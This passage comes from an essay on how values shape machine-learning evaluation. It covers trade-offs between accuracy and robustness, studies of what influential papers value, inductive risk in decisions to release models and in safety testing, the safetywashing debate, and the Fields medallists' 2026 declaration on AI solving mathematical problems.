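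Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on how testers measure each property. Suppose testers adopt a stronger attack that halves the robustness scores, to 20 for A and 30 for B. The gap in robustness is now 10 points, and A leads if accuracy gets more than 10/17 of the weight, or about 59%. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, B led by 75.0 to 71.2 before the change and A leads by 63.2 to 63.0 after it, although the methods and the weights are the same.

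A hospital could set a minimum score instead of choosing weights. If it requires a robustness score of at least 50 on the original test, A is excluded, however accurate it is. But choosing the minimum is also a judgement about what matters. The hospital can avoid that judgement only if one method is better on every measure. For example, a method that scored 93 on accuracy and 65 on robustness would beat both A and B with any weights.

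### Objective results and later successes

Dotan and Milli can accept that results are objective once researchers have fixed a target, since their argument is about the choice of target. AlexNet, for example, made fewer errors than the runner-up regardless of what anyone values. But no further measurement of methods A and B could settle which is better overall without a view on how much each criterion should count.

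The choice of target is also partly a factual matter. People who took ImageNet seriously were predicting that success there would carry over to other tasks. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, thought it was clear that a system that did very well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. People can check such predictions, and the broader hope that neural networks would succeed elsewhere has largely proved right. In 2020, Dotan and Milli listed logical reasoning among the areas where deep learning performed worse than other methods, but by September 2026 a language model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4.

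The mathematician Timothy Gowers and his group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) concedes that language models can now prove such theorems without his group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work. His group and the developers of language models were committed to different methods but agreed on at least one test of success. Standards therefore don't always depend on the type of model a researcher prefers, contrary to what Dotan and Milli's more general claim implies. Gowers still thinks it is valuable to understand how people prove theorems, and further machine proofs couldn't show that he is wrong about that.

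The later successes do not disprove other parts of the argument. They took enormous amounts of data and computation, so they are not evidence that deep learning is the best method without such resources. Researchers also put most of their effort into neural networks after 2012, and nobody knows how far the alternatives would have come with the same support. Improving accuracy also did not improve performance on every other target. Better ImageNet classifiers did better on new photographs, but the most accurate ones still fail almost completely against attackers unless their developers add a defence. The focus on accuracy greatly improved capability and some kinds of robustness, but those gains are very little evidence of progress on other properties.

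### What influential papers value

How researchers justify their work gives some idea of how much weight they give to different qualities. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noted every quality presented as desirable, and found 59 such values.

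| What the paper contains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Rigorously connects the work to a need of society | 4% |
| Mentions any possible negative effect | 2% |

Performance dominates even more than the table suggests. The papers mostly treated a model as generalising well if it performed well on several datasets or tasks, so the second value, generalisation, is largely another form of performance. They presented efficiency more often as a way to train larger models than as a way to save resources. Birhane and colleagues also found that the papers used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. A reader could easily take a claim of progress to cover more than the scores behind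 it.

The figure of 96% doesn't show that nearly all the papers neglected safety. "Performance" is a broad category, and one of the random examples Birhane and colleagues give of it is a sentence about accuracy under attack, so a paper entirely about robustness could count as valuing performance. The figures for negative effects and social needs are harder to dismiss, especially since some of the papers dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces in video.

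Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, so their percentages don't describe the whole field. Two readers of the same paper agreed only moderately about which values it expressed (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the readers agreed well on which values were most common overall. The papers also predate the NeurIPS requirement to discuss broader impact, and the share of papers that mention possible harms has probably risen since.

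*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) combines these findings with Dotan and Milli's argument to claim that the field's emphasis on performance influences what other researchers work on, which pushes the field further towards performance. This loop is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence about how researchers choose their projects, which a count of values in finished papers doesn't provide. The two studies it combines also aren't independent, since Dotan is an author of both.

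### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

Values can also enter after researchers have agreed on a target, when they decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough. How probable it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

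The decision to release an AI model has the same structure. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, R the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and W the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if pR is less than (1 − p)W, which means:

p < W / (W + R)

If releasing a dangerous model is 4 times as bad as withholding a safe one, release is justified only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two people who agree that the probability is 5% can therefore disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

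The standard reply is that scientists can report the 5% and leave the decision, and the value judgements it involves, to the company or regulator that acts on the estimate. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defends this view.

Rudner had already answered an earlier version of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, so the same problem arises. This isn't very convincing, because someone can offer an estimate as their best guess without accepting it as established. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policymakers.

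Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better answer to Jeffrey. Scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret them. The people who make the final decision usually don't hear of these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. If the researchers set a strict standard of statistical significance, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harms.

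The same trade-off occurs in safety testing. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 5% of tasks, and a tester runs its successor on 100 tasks to find out whether it misbehaves more often.

| Rule for reporting that the new model is worse | False alarm, if its true rate is still 5% | Missed problem, if its true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more violations | 13% | 21% |
| 10 or more violations | 3% | 45% |

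A tester who follows the common practice of keeping false alarms below 5% would use the second rule and miss almost half of the cases in which misbehaviour had doubled. That standard may suit a researcher who doesn't want to publish a false finding, but it is a strange one for protecting users. More data can reduce both error rates, to about 3% or less with 400 tasks and a limit of 29 violations. Someone still has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies running more tasks.

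Jeffrey's advice works well for this choice, because the tester can publish the number of violations and readers can apply whatever rule they prefer. It works less well for the many small decisions that produce the number. On MASK, an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, and in the fine-tuning experiments, an automated judge classed single-letter replies as harmful. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't undo such decisions. Publishing the individual replies would help, though few readers have time to go through thousands of them.

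### Defining safety research by its independence from capability

The choice of target also affects which work counts as safety research. In their study of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Under this definition, a project contributes to safety only if it achieves something that gains in general capability would not have brought anyway.

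The definition makes safetywashing harder and steers money and talented people away from problems that commercial research will probably solve without them. It also discourages projects that improve a safety score by making models more capable, and thus more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

But it can rank projects in an order that users would not choose. Suppose that each point of general capability normally brings one point on a safety test, and compare two invented projects:

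| Project | Capability gain | Safety gain | Safety gain beyond what capability brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 5 |

People who accept every number in the table can still reach different conclusions about the two projects. Project Y is the better safety project by the proposed definition. A user who cares only about the behaviour the test measures would prefer the model from project X. A regulator concerned with net risk can't choose between the models using the table, because it doesn't show how much more damage the model from project X could do.

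Under the definition, whether a topic counts as safety research also depends on which models someone compares, and when. Larger models once did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA and later did better. As ordinary accuracy rises, robustness to attacks falls in one set of image classifiers and rises in another. It would be odd for defending classifiers against attackers to stop counting as safety research because someone compared a different set.

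Any cut-off between separable and inseparable work, such as Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.40, also carries inductive risk. A stricter cut-off would exclude more disguised capability research, but also more work that really improves safety. Which mistake is worse depends on whether a funder worries more about wasting money or about neglecting a useful method.

Other researchers draw the boundary between safety and capability differently, or don't draw one. Rabanser and colleagues include predictability in their measure of reliability even though it rises closely with accuracy. That is reasonable for an airline, which loses money when an agent refunds the wrong amount, whatever the cause. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks themselves to penalise wrong answers, which would deliberately link capability and truthfulness more closely by giving developers who compete on capability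 a reason to reduce false statements. Even adamk and colleagues, who support the definition, would ideally like training to tie safety and capability together.

Birhane and colleagues suggest a much broader target, in which "success" could mean machine learning that is increasingly safe, is based on people's consent, or gives the communities it affects a say. Whether these goals are worthwhile does not depend on their correlation with capability.

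Separability is a good standard for deciding whether a research project deserves credit for improving safety, but a poor one for deciding which problems matter or whether a particular model is safe enough. A model's mistake does the same harm to a person whether or not more capability would have prevented it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

There is also a dispute about evaluation targets in mathematics. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

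*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16.

The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system may produce the solution without anyone going through this process, in which case the solution is no longer good evidence of understanding. This is another case of Goodhart's law. The medallists think the mass production of results could do more harm than a misleading measure, by damaging the community that turns proofs into shared knowledge. They also think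 rushed announcements leave too little time to credit the earlier work a solution depends on.

Mathematicians treat the solution of a famous problem as a sign that people understand the subject better, while AI companies treat it as a sign that a model can reason. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry regards proving theorems as a key to more general reasoning. A correct proof of a famous conjecture is excellent evidence that a model can reason about mathematics, but much weaker evidence that people now understand the subject better. Mathematicians and companies can therefore agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether it is the kind of progress that matters.

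Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because he thinks mathematicians legitimately differ about their goals. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that they are wrong. His own childhood illustrates the medallists' point well, though. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and noticed that if he took the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those, and kept going, he eventually got the same number every time. A benchmark that scored only the proof would have given him zero, but when he later studied the topic, he understood it much better for having found the pattern himself.

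In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the declaration by arguing that what counts as understanding has always changed. He points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, that the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. This last comparison is less reassuring than Nguyen suggests, because someone who uses another mathematician's theorem can usually find a person who understands the proof, but there may not yet be such a person for a machine-written proof.

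M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks the medallists should have examined their own profession. Universities judge young mathematicians by their lists of publications, and journals compete for results. After rewarding output for decades, mathematicians can't easily complain that machines have become very good at producing it. This criticism seems fair, and it also explains why the target will be hard to change. Solved problems are easy to count, and the declaration doesn't propose a way to measure understanding.
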